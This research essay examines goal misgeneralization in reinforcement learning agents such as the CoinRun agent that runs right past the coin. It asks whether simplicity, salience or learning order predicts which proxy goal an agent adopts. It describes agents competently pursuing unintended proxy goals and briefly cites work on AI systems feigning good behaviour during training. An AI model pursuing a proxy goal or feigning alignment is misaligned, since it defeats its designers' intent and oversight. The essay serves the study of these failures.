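# Do trained agents adopt the simplest goal that fits their training? Simplicity predictions tested against known proxy goals

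## What is being tested, and which agents supply the cases?

CoinRun is a platform video game that researchers use to train and test agents. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

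A common explanation is that neural networks favour simple functions, and that "go right" is simpler than "get the coin". If so, the explanation should hold for other agents, and researchers have described several whose learned goal differed from the intended one in a similar way. Most of these agents are small networks trained between 2021 and 2023.

### Reward, policy and levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. CoinRun gives a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, is here a neural network. Training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

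A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues typically trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the agent, without further training, on levels that differed from the training levels in a way they had chosen.

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the reward to make the agent pursue, in this case reaching the coin. A proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level, earns similar reward in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those in training. An agent that gets stuck or dies on the new levels does not meet this definition, because its failure is one of capability. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean what the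 agent's behaviour appears to optimize, and they do not claim that the network contains an inner process that searches for ways to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the paths an agent takes through the test levels. One is that the agent pursues some reward function, and the other is that it is a "device", which reacts by a fixed rule and has no goal. The probability of the paths under each explanation is averaged over many possible reward functions or rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test and its paths are more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation. They checked this method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered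 at random and could follow a memorized route only if it stumbled on it.

The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers inferred each video-game agent's learned goal from its behavior. They concede that other descriptions might fit. For instance, the CoinRun agent could have been heading for a tall wall. "The agent learned to go right" is therefore a hypothesis that needs evidence before anyone asks whether going right is simple.

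Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail in new environments. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure, because an agent can still learn the intended goal of pursuing the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can end up with an undesired goal even when its designers specified the reward correctly.

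### Why the reward leaves the choice open

Suppose one policy steers toward the coin and another keeps going right. Both reach the coin on every CoinRun training level and receive a reward of 10. Training changes the weights based on the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and these give no reason to reject either policy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal, so training on that level can penalize that policy.

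A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total on any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. The proxy policy then loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, say within a margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy falls within that margin, so training may produce it. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. They note that it establishes that goal misgeneralization is possible but does not model which policy a network will settle on.

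Since the reward can't break the tie, the network's design, the learning algorithm and the seed (the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights) must do so. Inductive biases are the built-in tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on these biases. That follows almost from logic alone, and the dispute is over which goals the biases favour.

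### Simplicity and its two rivals

Three hypotheses compete, and each one permits a test:

- Simplicity: among the goals that earn near-maximal reward in training, an agent adopts the one that ranks as least complex on a measure chosen in advance.
- Salience: among those goals, an agent adopts the one whose cue is most prominent in its input, so that making a rival cue larger or brighter can change the goal while the reward stays the same.
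- Early learnability: an agent adopts the goal whose behaviour it can acquire soonest and that first begins to earn reward, so that a change in what it learns first can change the goal it ends with.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a post by two summer school participants, Stefan and Julian, explains why these agents might favor simple goals. They suspect that a simple goal needs fewer of the network's weights to encode it. The remaining weights can then take any value, so the settings that produce the simple goal fill a region of higher dimension. In a space of three weights, for example, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search that starts at random is more likely to run into the surface. Stefan and Julian proposed experiments to check this, such as retraining a few hundred perturbed copies of a network and examining where they end up,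 but had no time to run them.

Networks encode policies, but the question is about goals, so Stefan and Julian also rely on the intuition that simple goals generally allow simple policies. That may well be true of "go right", but it is less obvious for a goal that takes elaborate navigation to reach. Theory is better developed for networks that classify data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, for example, treat learning as a search for the shortest joint description of a rule and the data. But a classifier learns from a labelled set that someone else collected, whereas an agent's own actions determine what it sees next.

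The idea of salience comes from research on image classifiers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. An object that covers more pixels is more available. In CoinRun, an agent may therefore learn to head for the end wall instead of the coin because the coin is small, even if "touch the coin" is a short description of a goal.

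The third hypothesis comes from a reader's comment under Stefan and Julian's post. The comment recommends thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics", meaning more about the order in which a network learns things and less about which final state is most favourable. An agent that already runs right collects nearly every coin in training, so it has little to gain from learning to look for one. Brown and Young (2026) report a related effect in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one target object and then on another, and values that the agents acquired in the first stage persisted after the second.

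Langosco and colleagues suggested that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it relies on cues that are "simpler" or "more favored by the inductive biases of the model", or because it is "denser than the intended objective", meaning that the agent succeeds more often. They expected this but did not test it, and they left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work. Their list does not single out simplicity. Density fits an explanation based on early learnability at least as well as one based on simplicity, and any result would be consistent with "favored by the inductive biases".

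The three hypotheses often make the same prediction, since a large, bright object can also be easy to describe and quick to learn, but sometimes their predictions differ. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points to ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, which can come to rely on shape although they learn colour first. At least in classifiers, then, the feature learned first is evidently not always the one the network ends up relying on. Cases where the hypotheses disagree are much more useful for testing them than cases where they agree.

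### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts from a list of candidate goals that fit the training data. For CoinRun, the list has to include at least reaching the coin, reaching the end of the level, touching the end wall and moving right. It should leave out goals that fail in training. For example, if an agent has to survive monsters while it gathers apples, the very simple goal "collect apples and ignore everything else" would fail, so an agent that doesn't adopt it is not evidence against the simplicity prediction.

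The candidate goals must then be ranked by simplicity, without looking at the agent's behaviour. There are several complexity measures for doing this, and they may rank the goals differently.

Finally, the test levels must distinguish between the candidate goals. Moving the coin distinguishes seeking the coin from seeking the end of the level, but not moving right from seeking the wall. To separate those two, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a wall the agent could pass through. Even a clear result from one environment is weak evidence, because a random guess between two candidates would be right half the time.

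Informal versions of the simplicity explanation go wrong by ranking the goals after seeing what the agent does. Someone watches the agent run past the coin and concludes that running right must have been the simpler goal. If the agent had chased the coin, the same person could have said that a single yellow object is simpler than a direction of travel plus a place to stop. The explanation would fit either outcome, so it doesn't predict which goal the agent will adopt.

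In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith calls this usage "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" means only "more probable to begin with". Occam's razor, by contrast, is the claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent definition are more likely to be true, and that claim could be wrong. Carlsmith observes that people who take the razor for granted easily conflate the two.

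Some of the technical literature has this problem too. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features are "(by definition) quickly learned". This suits their purpose of suppressing such features, and they acknowledge that simple and early-learned do not match one to one, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. But their definition rules out any case in which simplicity and early learnability differ.

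*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this circularity by measuring a feature's simplicity as the number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. This count does not depend on what any trained network does, so the experiments could have contradicted the hypothesis. Instead, networks given one simple feature and 249 complex ones relied exclusively on the simple one, which supports simplicity bias in classifiers trained on synthetic data.

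The same objection applies to the rivals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to fetch objects of various colours and shapes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 different pairs. They rank the features' salience from these choices, so salience in their sense cannot explain the same choices. It can still predict the choices of agents that were not used for the ranking, and Brown and Young report that their model of how values develop generalizes to kinds of training it was not fitted to. Hermann and colleagues avoid the problem because they set the availability of each feature themselves before training.

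### The cases

Six cases recur in this literature. Langosco and colleagues built the first four in the table. The shield and tree cases come from Shah and colleagues and are set in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. The tree case has no separate test because the agent learns throughout.

The sample is also biased toward agents that learned proxies. Langosco and colleagues set out to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and they chose environments with a plausible proxy. Agents that learned the intended goal were less likely to be reported, including any for which that goal was also the simplest. The cases can help test whether simplicity predicts which proxy an agent learned, but they are a poor guide to how often agents learn proxies.

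| Case | Training | What changes | Goals that compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Reach the coin, or go to the right-hand end |
| Cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Reach the cheese, or go to the corner |
| Coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line appear together | Follow the colour, or follow the shape |
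| Keys | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests, or collect keys |
| Shields | Reward for apples; short runs with many monsters, which shields destroy | Longer runs in which the monsters eventually disappear | Collect shields only while monsters remain, or collect them always |
| Trees | Reward for chopping trees, which regrow faster when more are standing | The number of trees left, within one unending run | Chop only when enough trees remain, or chop regardless |

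## How can two goals be ranked by simplicity before looking at what the agent did?

The usual way to rank two goals by simplicity is to write each one as a program and compare the lengths. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program in some chosen language that outputs it. A 32-character string that repeats "ab" can be produced by a very short program, such as "write 'ab' 16 times". A string of 32 random characters probably has no program shorter than a command to print all 32.

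No program can compute K for every object, so researchers estimate it by compression. The compressed version of a string and the decompressor together form a program that outputs the original, so their combined length is an upper limit on K. The true value may be lower, because the compressor may have missed a pattern.

A more serious problem for ranking goals is that K depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every object x, because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other, and the interpreter has a fixed length whatever program it runs. A c of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits. But "go right" and "get the coin" may differ by only a few bits, so a change of language can easily reverse their order.

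Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant bounding how much description lengths differ between two languages can be arbitrarily large. One can always construct a language that gives a favoured object the code "0" and all its rivals extremely long codes. They describe defining a "reasonable" language as a long-standing open problem. Choosing the language before seeing the agent's behaviour stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the result, but the choice can still be a bad one.

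### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a language has 16 primitives, or basic words, so it takes 4 bits to specify each one. (The numbers here are invented.) For the maze agent, "path to corner" uses two words, PATH-TO and CORNER, and takes 8 bits. "Path to the found cheese" uses three, PATH-TO, FIND and CHEESE, because the agent has to locate the cheese first, so it takes 12 bits.

In its quantitative form, the simplicity hypothesis gives each goal a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the probability. The ratio of the corner goal's prior to the cheese goal's is then 2^(−8) / 2^(−12) = 2^4, or 16 to 1. Both goals earn full reward on the training levels, so the reward does not change this ratio. If these were the only two candidates, about 94% of trained agents should head for the corner.

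If CHEESE-POSITION replaces an unused word in the language, "path to cheese-position" takes 8 bits, the ratio becomes 1 to 1, and the hypothesis predicts an even split. If the language also lacks a word for the corner, so that a program has to specify TOP and RIGHT separately, the corner takes 12 bits and the hypothesis predicts that the cheese is the more likely goal.

| Vocabulary | Corner | Cheese | Ratio, corner to cheese |
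|---|---|---|---|
| CORNER is a word; the cheese has to be found | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 to 1 |
| CORNER and CHEESE-POSITION are both words | 8 bits | 8 bits | 1 to 1 |
| CHEESE-POSITION is a word; the corner is TOP plus RIGHT | 12 bits | 8 bits | 1 to 16 |

The maze and the reward are the same in every row, and none of the three vocabularies is obviously unreasonable. A network's primitives presumably depend on its input and its layers. For example, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a 13-by-13 grid. Its observation includes a separate grid of numbers for the cheese, with a 1 in the cheese's square and a 0 everywhere else, so the agent receives the cheese's position almost ready-made. An agent that sees a screen of pixels has to pick out the cheese by its colour and shape,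 so the two goals might rank differently for it, even though the task looks the same to a person.

The ranking is clearer in the coin case. "Right" is a single word and takes 4 bits, while "path to the found coin" takes 12, so "right" is favored by 2^8, or 256 to 1. If the coin's position is a primitive, seeking the coin still takes 8 bits, and "right" is favored by 16 to 1. No goal can be shorter than one word, so as long as the language has a word for "right", another goal can at best tie with it.

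These counts leave out everything else the agent has to do, such as jumping over obstacles. Suppose the code for jumping takes 40 bits. "Right" then takes 44 bits and seeking the coin takes 52, so the ratio is still 256 to 1. In general, if two goals take A and B bits on top of shared skills that take S bits, the ratio is 2^(−(S+A)) / 2^(−(S+B)) = 2^(B−A), and S cancels. The same goes for path-finding in the maze. If PATH-TO is a 60-bit routine instead of a 4-bit word, the corner takes 64 bits and the cheese takes 68, so the ratio remains 16 to 1. We can therefore compare the goals without working out how complex jumping or path-finding is.

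But a skill cancels only if both goals need it. Suppose "right" means holding down one key and jumping when necessary, with no path-finding. The 60-bit path-finding routine then adds only to the coin goal's total. The totals are 44 bits for "right" and 108 for the coin, which gives an absurd ratio of 2^64 to 1. If getting past the obstacles also takes path-finding, the totals are 104 and 108, and the ratio falls to 16 to 1. Most of the difficulty in such a comparison is therefore in deciding which skills the goals share.

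### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

"Path to corner" combines a goal with a method of reaching it. Armstrong and Mindermann separate the two into a reward function, which specifies what is desirable, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. They ask whether an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation could work out what that person wants. They prove that observation alone is not enough, because any reward function can produce any policy when paired with a suitable planner.

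One might hope that simplicity would pick out the right pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Take any policy, and consider three ways of explaining it:

- The planner ignores the reward and always outputs this policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner greedily takes whichever action pays most at once, and the reward is 1 for each action the policy would have taken anyway.
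- The planner takes whichever action pays least, and the reward is the negative of the one just described.

Each of these degenerate explanations takes only slightly more code than the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because it must be enough to generate the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person's wants and biases to be longer than the degenerate explanations.

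A ranking of goals therefore has to hold the planner fixed. In the maze example, both programs use PATH-TO and differ only in the destination. If the planner could vary too, "reach the corner" with an ordinary planner and "avoid the corner" with a planner that minimises its reward would be about equally simple and describe the same behaviour.

### Do networks favour short programs?

The rule that each extra bit halves a goal's probability needs support, because training a network does not involve choosing between programs in a 16-word language. The best-known support is *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function, so some functions turn up much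 more often than others when the weights are repeatedly set at random.

Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from earlier work on input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). If a is 0.5, halving the bound takes two extra bits, and the 16-to-1 ratio in the maze example would shrink to 4 to 1.

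They tested this on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to these counts suggests that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the functions with high probability had low complexity on a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which common file compressors use. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, so the result does not depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure alone.

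For a more realistic case, they looked at how a four-layer convolutional network, a type often used for images, labelled 1,000 photographs under 250 random settings of its weights. Simpler labellings were again more probable, on a different measure of complexity. These networks are all classifiers, and the functions are lists of labels.

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it does not guarantee that a simple function is probable. A lower K for "go right" therefore does not imply that random weights produce it more often than "get the coin". *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines simple functions that have low probability, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of them as a signature of simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and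 colleagues mention a statistical result that helps somewhat, which is that randomly sampled outputs typically lie close to the bound. They also state that the theory predicts the form of a map's bias if there is one, but does not prove that the map is biased.

This bias in randomly set weights would matter little if training overrode it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) checked this by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment until they made no errors on the training set. They identified each network's function by its labels on a test set and counted how often training found each function. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two agreed well for several kinds of network, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The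 researchers attribute most of the networks' preferences to the parameter-function map, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the choice of optimizer.

This still leaves open whether simplicity or some other property of these networks makes them generalize well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the networks' bias toward simple functions. In networks with tanh activation functions, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens this bias. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. This is good evidence that simplicity bias affects which function a small classifier learns.

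### From functions to goals

Predicting an agent's goal from these results takes several more steps. The first is to choose the situations in which to compare the policies. One could list a policy's actions in a fixed set of situations and compress the list, much as Valle Pérez and colleagues did with labels. But a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right may produce the same list on the CoinRun training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The list therefore has to include levels where the two policies act differently, and the estimated difference in complexity will depend on which levels are chosen and how many.

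A goal also corresponds to many policies. An agent can reach the corner of a maze by different routes and react in different ways to levels it never saw in training. The chance of getting a goal from random weights is the sum over all the policies that pursue it. Suppose one goal has a single 8-bit policy and another has sixteen 12-bit policies. The second goal's total is 16 × 2^(−12) = 2^(−8), the same as the first's. These numbers are invented too, but the effect occurs in real classifiers. Mingard and colleagues note that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In a strongly biased network, this growth cancels the fall in each function's probability as K rises, so the network is about as likely to compute some complex function as some simple one.

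Mingard and colleagues found that probabilities among functions that fit the same training set can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the effects of the optimizer look minor next to differences that large. A ratio of 16 to 1 is little more than one order of magnitude, so a change of batch size or learning rate might well reverse it. The theory also may not apply to a short list of goals, because one proposed condition for simplicity bias is that the map has many possible outputs.

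### Free weights

In a 2022 forum post, Stefan and Julian argue that a simpler goal leaves more weights free and so fills more of parameter space, as a surface fills more space than a line. The comparison works if each fixed weight is allowed some tolerance. Without that tolerance, a surface and a line both have zero volume in a three-dimensional space, and a random search would hit neither.

Suppose that every weight lies between 0 and 1, and that encoding a goal requires some of them to fall in a particular sixteenth of that range. Each such requirement divides the available volume by 16. Specifying which sixteenth takes 4 bits, so bits and volume measure the same thing. A goal that fixes three weights this way has a sixteenth of the volume of a goal that fixes two, the same 16 to 1 ratio as in the maze. Real networks are much messier, since they can spread one piece of information over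 thousands of weights and may use the same weights for several purposes.

Because the weights encode a policy and not a goal, the argument also works only if simple goals have simple policies. Stefan and Julian expect a simple goal to have both simple and complicated policies, and a complex goal to have only complicated ones. The simple goal's complicated policies would be lines within the surface. It is doubtful that simple goals have simple policies in the maze, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann remark, a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy that serves it, especially when the task involves planning. The argument can still work for the maze if both goals rely on the same navigation, because the weights that encode the navigation would cancel, as the bits did.

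Besides retraining perturbed copies of a network, the two authors proposed setting some of its units to random values and seeing how often the behaviour breaks, but they did not run this experiment either. A complex goal should depend on a larger share of the network, so the behaviour it produces should break more often. They call this a very indirect test, because many other properties affect how robust a network is.

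Both experiments start from a trained network, so neither ranks the goals in advance. A researcher could instead train one network on levels where only getting the coin is rewarded and another on levels where only going right is rewarded. They could then rank the goals by comparing the two networks before training an agent on the ambiguous levels.

### Measures that researchers can compute

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) take a simplicity measure from earlier work on neural networks and apply it to reinforcement learning networks. They set a network's weights at random, feed it a grid of 90,000 two-dimensional inputs, and treat its outputs as a greyscale image. A Fourier transform splits the image into variations of different frequencies. The complexity c is the average frequency, weighted by strength, and the simplicity score is the average of 1/c over 100 random settings of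 the weights. They measure the score before training because an agent's training data keep changing, which makes trained networks hard to compare.

Network designs with higher scores earned more reward on difficult tasks that involve controlling simulated humanoids and dogs. But Lee and colleagues score each design as a whole. An agent that learns to seek the coin and one that learns to go right can have the same design, so both would get the same score. One could instead calculate c for two hand-written policies, though Lee and colleagues do not do this. A policy that always outputs "right" would get the lowest possible value because its output never varies. This approach would require choosing inputs, since a two-dimensional grid contains no coins or walls.

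The share of parameter space is closer to what Stefan and Julian had in mind. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the probability that random initial weights would land in the same neighbourhood as a trained network. The method measures how far the weights can move from the trained network in random directions before its behaviour changes by more than a set amount. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits.

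Such numbers make it hard to detect a small difference between two goals. A gap of 4 bits would be about one part in 300 million of the Pythia figure. The simplest version of the estimator is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often in directions where behaviour changes slowly, but it can still underestimate. The method might still work for a game-playing agent, which may be smaller than Pythia, and the true gap between two goals could be far more than 4 bits. Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare networks that generalize well with networks that generalize badly, and to follow a language model through training. Neither use compares an agent's rival goals. They think training probably does not sample solutions strictly in proportion to their prior probability and fit, but they find a weaker version reasonable, in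 which volume decides between separate regions of good solutions.

Elliott and colleagues came closest to ranking an agent's policies by volume. They estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of good solutions shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. It was lower when their agent simply moved up and left, towards the usual place of the cheese, than when it later went straight to the cheese. This agrees with the intuition that the corner is simpler. However, they took the measurements during training, and the cheese was often elsewhere, so moving up and left earned less reward than going straight to the cheese, whereas rival goals earn the same reward on levels that don't distinguish between them.

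Probes might help with the choice of language. A probe is a small model trained to read information, such as the position of the coin, from a network's internal activity. If a very simple probe succeeds after a few examples, that information is readily available, and it makes sense to count it as a primitive for that network. To rank goals in advance, researchers would need the probe to work on an untrained network or one trained for another task. Even then, the probe would measure only the complexity of a cue, and researchers would still have to add the complexity of acting on it. It is unclear whether anyone has used probes to rank two goals of one agent this way.

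For the game-playing agents, the practical option is to choose a vocabulary, state it, and count by hand the terms each goal needs. The resulting prediction is trustworthy only if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the vocabulary. The prediction for "right" in the coin example meets this condition, but the one for "corner" in the maze does not.

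## Is moving right the simplest explanation of the CoinRun training levels?

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on levels where the coin lay at the far right, next to the end wall, and tested it with the coin moved. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and finished at the right-hand end.

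### Four goals that fit the training levels

At least four goals fit what the agent experienced in training: always move right, reach the end of the level, reach the end wall, and reach the coin. An agent that can get past the obstacles and pursues any of these goals collects the coin on every training level. All four goals require that skill, so it doesn't affect the comparison of their lengths.

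The invented language has 16 words, so each word takes 4 bits. "Right" takes one word, and "path to end" takes two if the language has a word for the end of a level. The wall and the coin take three words each because the agent has to find them before going to them, or two each if the language has words for their positions. The percentages in the table are the shares of trained agents that would adopt each goal if these were the only candidates and each extra bit halved a goal's probability.

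| Goal | Wall and coin have to be found | Wall and coin positions are words |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 4 bits, 93.4% | 4 bits, 84.2% |
| Reach the end of the level | 8 bits, 5.8% | 8 bits, 5.3% |
| Reach the end wall | 12 bits, 0.4% | 8 bits, 5.3% |
| Reach the coin | 12 bits, 0.4% | 8 bits, 5.3% |

"Move right" is the simplest goal under both vocabularies. Reaching the wall and reaching the coin are equally simple under both, so simplicity gives no reason to expect an agent to prefer either. The entry for reaching the end of the level probably understates that goal's complexity. The agent of Langosco and colleagues has no memory and sees a single image at a time, and little in that image marks the end of a level apart from the wall and the coin. Without a ready-made word for "end", that goal would be about as complex as reaching the wall.

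The summer school post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* compares a different pair, "pick up coin and go to end of level" and "go to end of level", and finds the second clearly simpler. But the longer goal contains the shorter one, so it would be more complex in almost any language used to describe them. It is also an odd goal to consider, because the coin is the only source of reward and an agent gains nothing by going on to the end after getting it. The fair comparison is with "get the coin" alone. The post mentions "always travel to the right" only in a footnote, as another goal that would do equally well in training.

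### A wall the agent can walk through

Moving the coin counts against only one of the four goals. To separate "move right" from "reach the end wall", Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It walked through in 114 of 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have had no reason to go further, so the result favours "move right" over "reach the end wall".

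A weakness of this test is that training never taught any agent to stop at a wall, even one whose goal was to reach it. In training the coin lay beside the wall, so an agent that got there collected its reward and had nothing left to do. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall might therefore touch it and then, out of habit, keep running. A stricter test would put the wall somewhere other than on the right and check whether the agent turns round. Stefan and Julian suggest something similar when they note that "travel right" and "go to the end" would lead to different behaviour if the agent started away from the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than the right edge.

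A later experiment gives some reason to take this weakness seriously. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then let it ask an expert for help on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent asked whenever it was uncertain which action to take, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. It asked most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent realizes there is no coin to be found. A more modest reading is that the agent never stood at the wall without a coin beside it during training, so it has no settled response to that situation.

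Even so, the agent responded the same way in all 114 cases, and "keep going right" predicts this without any extra assumption about habit. "Move right" is the best available description of how this agent behaves, and it is also the top-ranked goal.

### The critic seems to track the wall

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and PPO uses that estimate during training to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the CoinRun agent, both are small networks on top of a shared network that processes the image. The actor doesn't use the critic's estimates after training, so those estimates can be inconsistent with the actor's choices without any visible effect on behaviour.

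Two analyses of the critic seem to disagree about whether the coin affects its estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates for 950 images rose at the end of the level and did not respond to the coin. They also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall had a large influence on both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally had some. They conclude from these maps only that the wall influences the critic more than the coin does, since the coin might still have some influence.

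The critic appears to treat the wall as the sign of coming reward, while the actor runs through the wall when it can. This is hard to reconcile with the simplicity hypothesis as it is usually stated, which predicts that an agent will adopt the simplest goal that fits its training. A single training run, with one reward and one set of levels, left two proxies in the same agent. If the simplest goal is "move right", the hypothesis still has to explain why the critic did not learn it too.

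The best reply is that the actor and the critic compute different functions from the features they share, so each has its own list of candidates. "Right" is a candidate for the actor, which outputs an action, but the critic has to output a number that changes during a level. The algorithm discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward of 10 is worth about 6.1 from 500 steps away and about 9.0 from 100 steps away. "Right" doesn't help the critic estimate how far away the reward is, so the critic needs a cue in the image that the end is near. On the training levels, both the wall and the coin are such cues.

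This reply seems sound, but it limits what the hypothesis can explain. The wall and the coin tie in the ranking, so simplicity cannot explain why the critic came to rely on the wall. (The wall is much larger on the screen, which fits the salience hypothesis.) The reply also turns a claim about an agent's goal into a claim about each function that a network computes. Both versions make the same prediction for the actor, but anyone who says that "the agent" adopted the simplest goal is talking about the actor alone.

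### Does the agent ignore the coin?

Seeing the coin seems to make some difference to where the agent goes, although "ignores the coin" is a good summary of the videos. Langosco and colleagues compared the rate of goal misgeneralization on their test levels with a baseline in which the coin was invisible, so that an agent could collect it only by accident. The rate was lower when the coin was visible.

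Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, looked at the same question with a different baseline. They trained an agent by the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, collected it on 55.50%. On that many levels, the sampling error in the trained agent's score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is very unlikely to be chance. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think the whole gap could plausibly come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

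In observed runs, the agent carried on past the coin without seeking it out. On one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

The standard agent's score can be compared with that of an agent trained to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to present a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company of two of them. The algorithm explores 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produces two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which correspond to going right and getting the coin. A person then picks the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin on 71.70% of the levels, and it turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. It beat the crude policy by 16.20 points, and the standard agent beat that policy by a little over a fifth as much.

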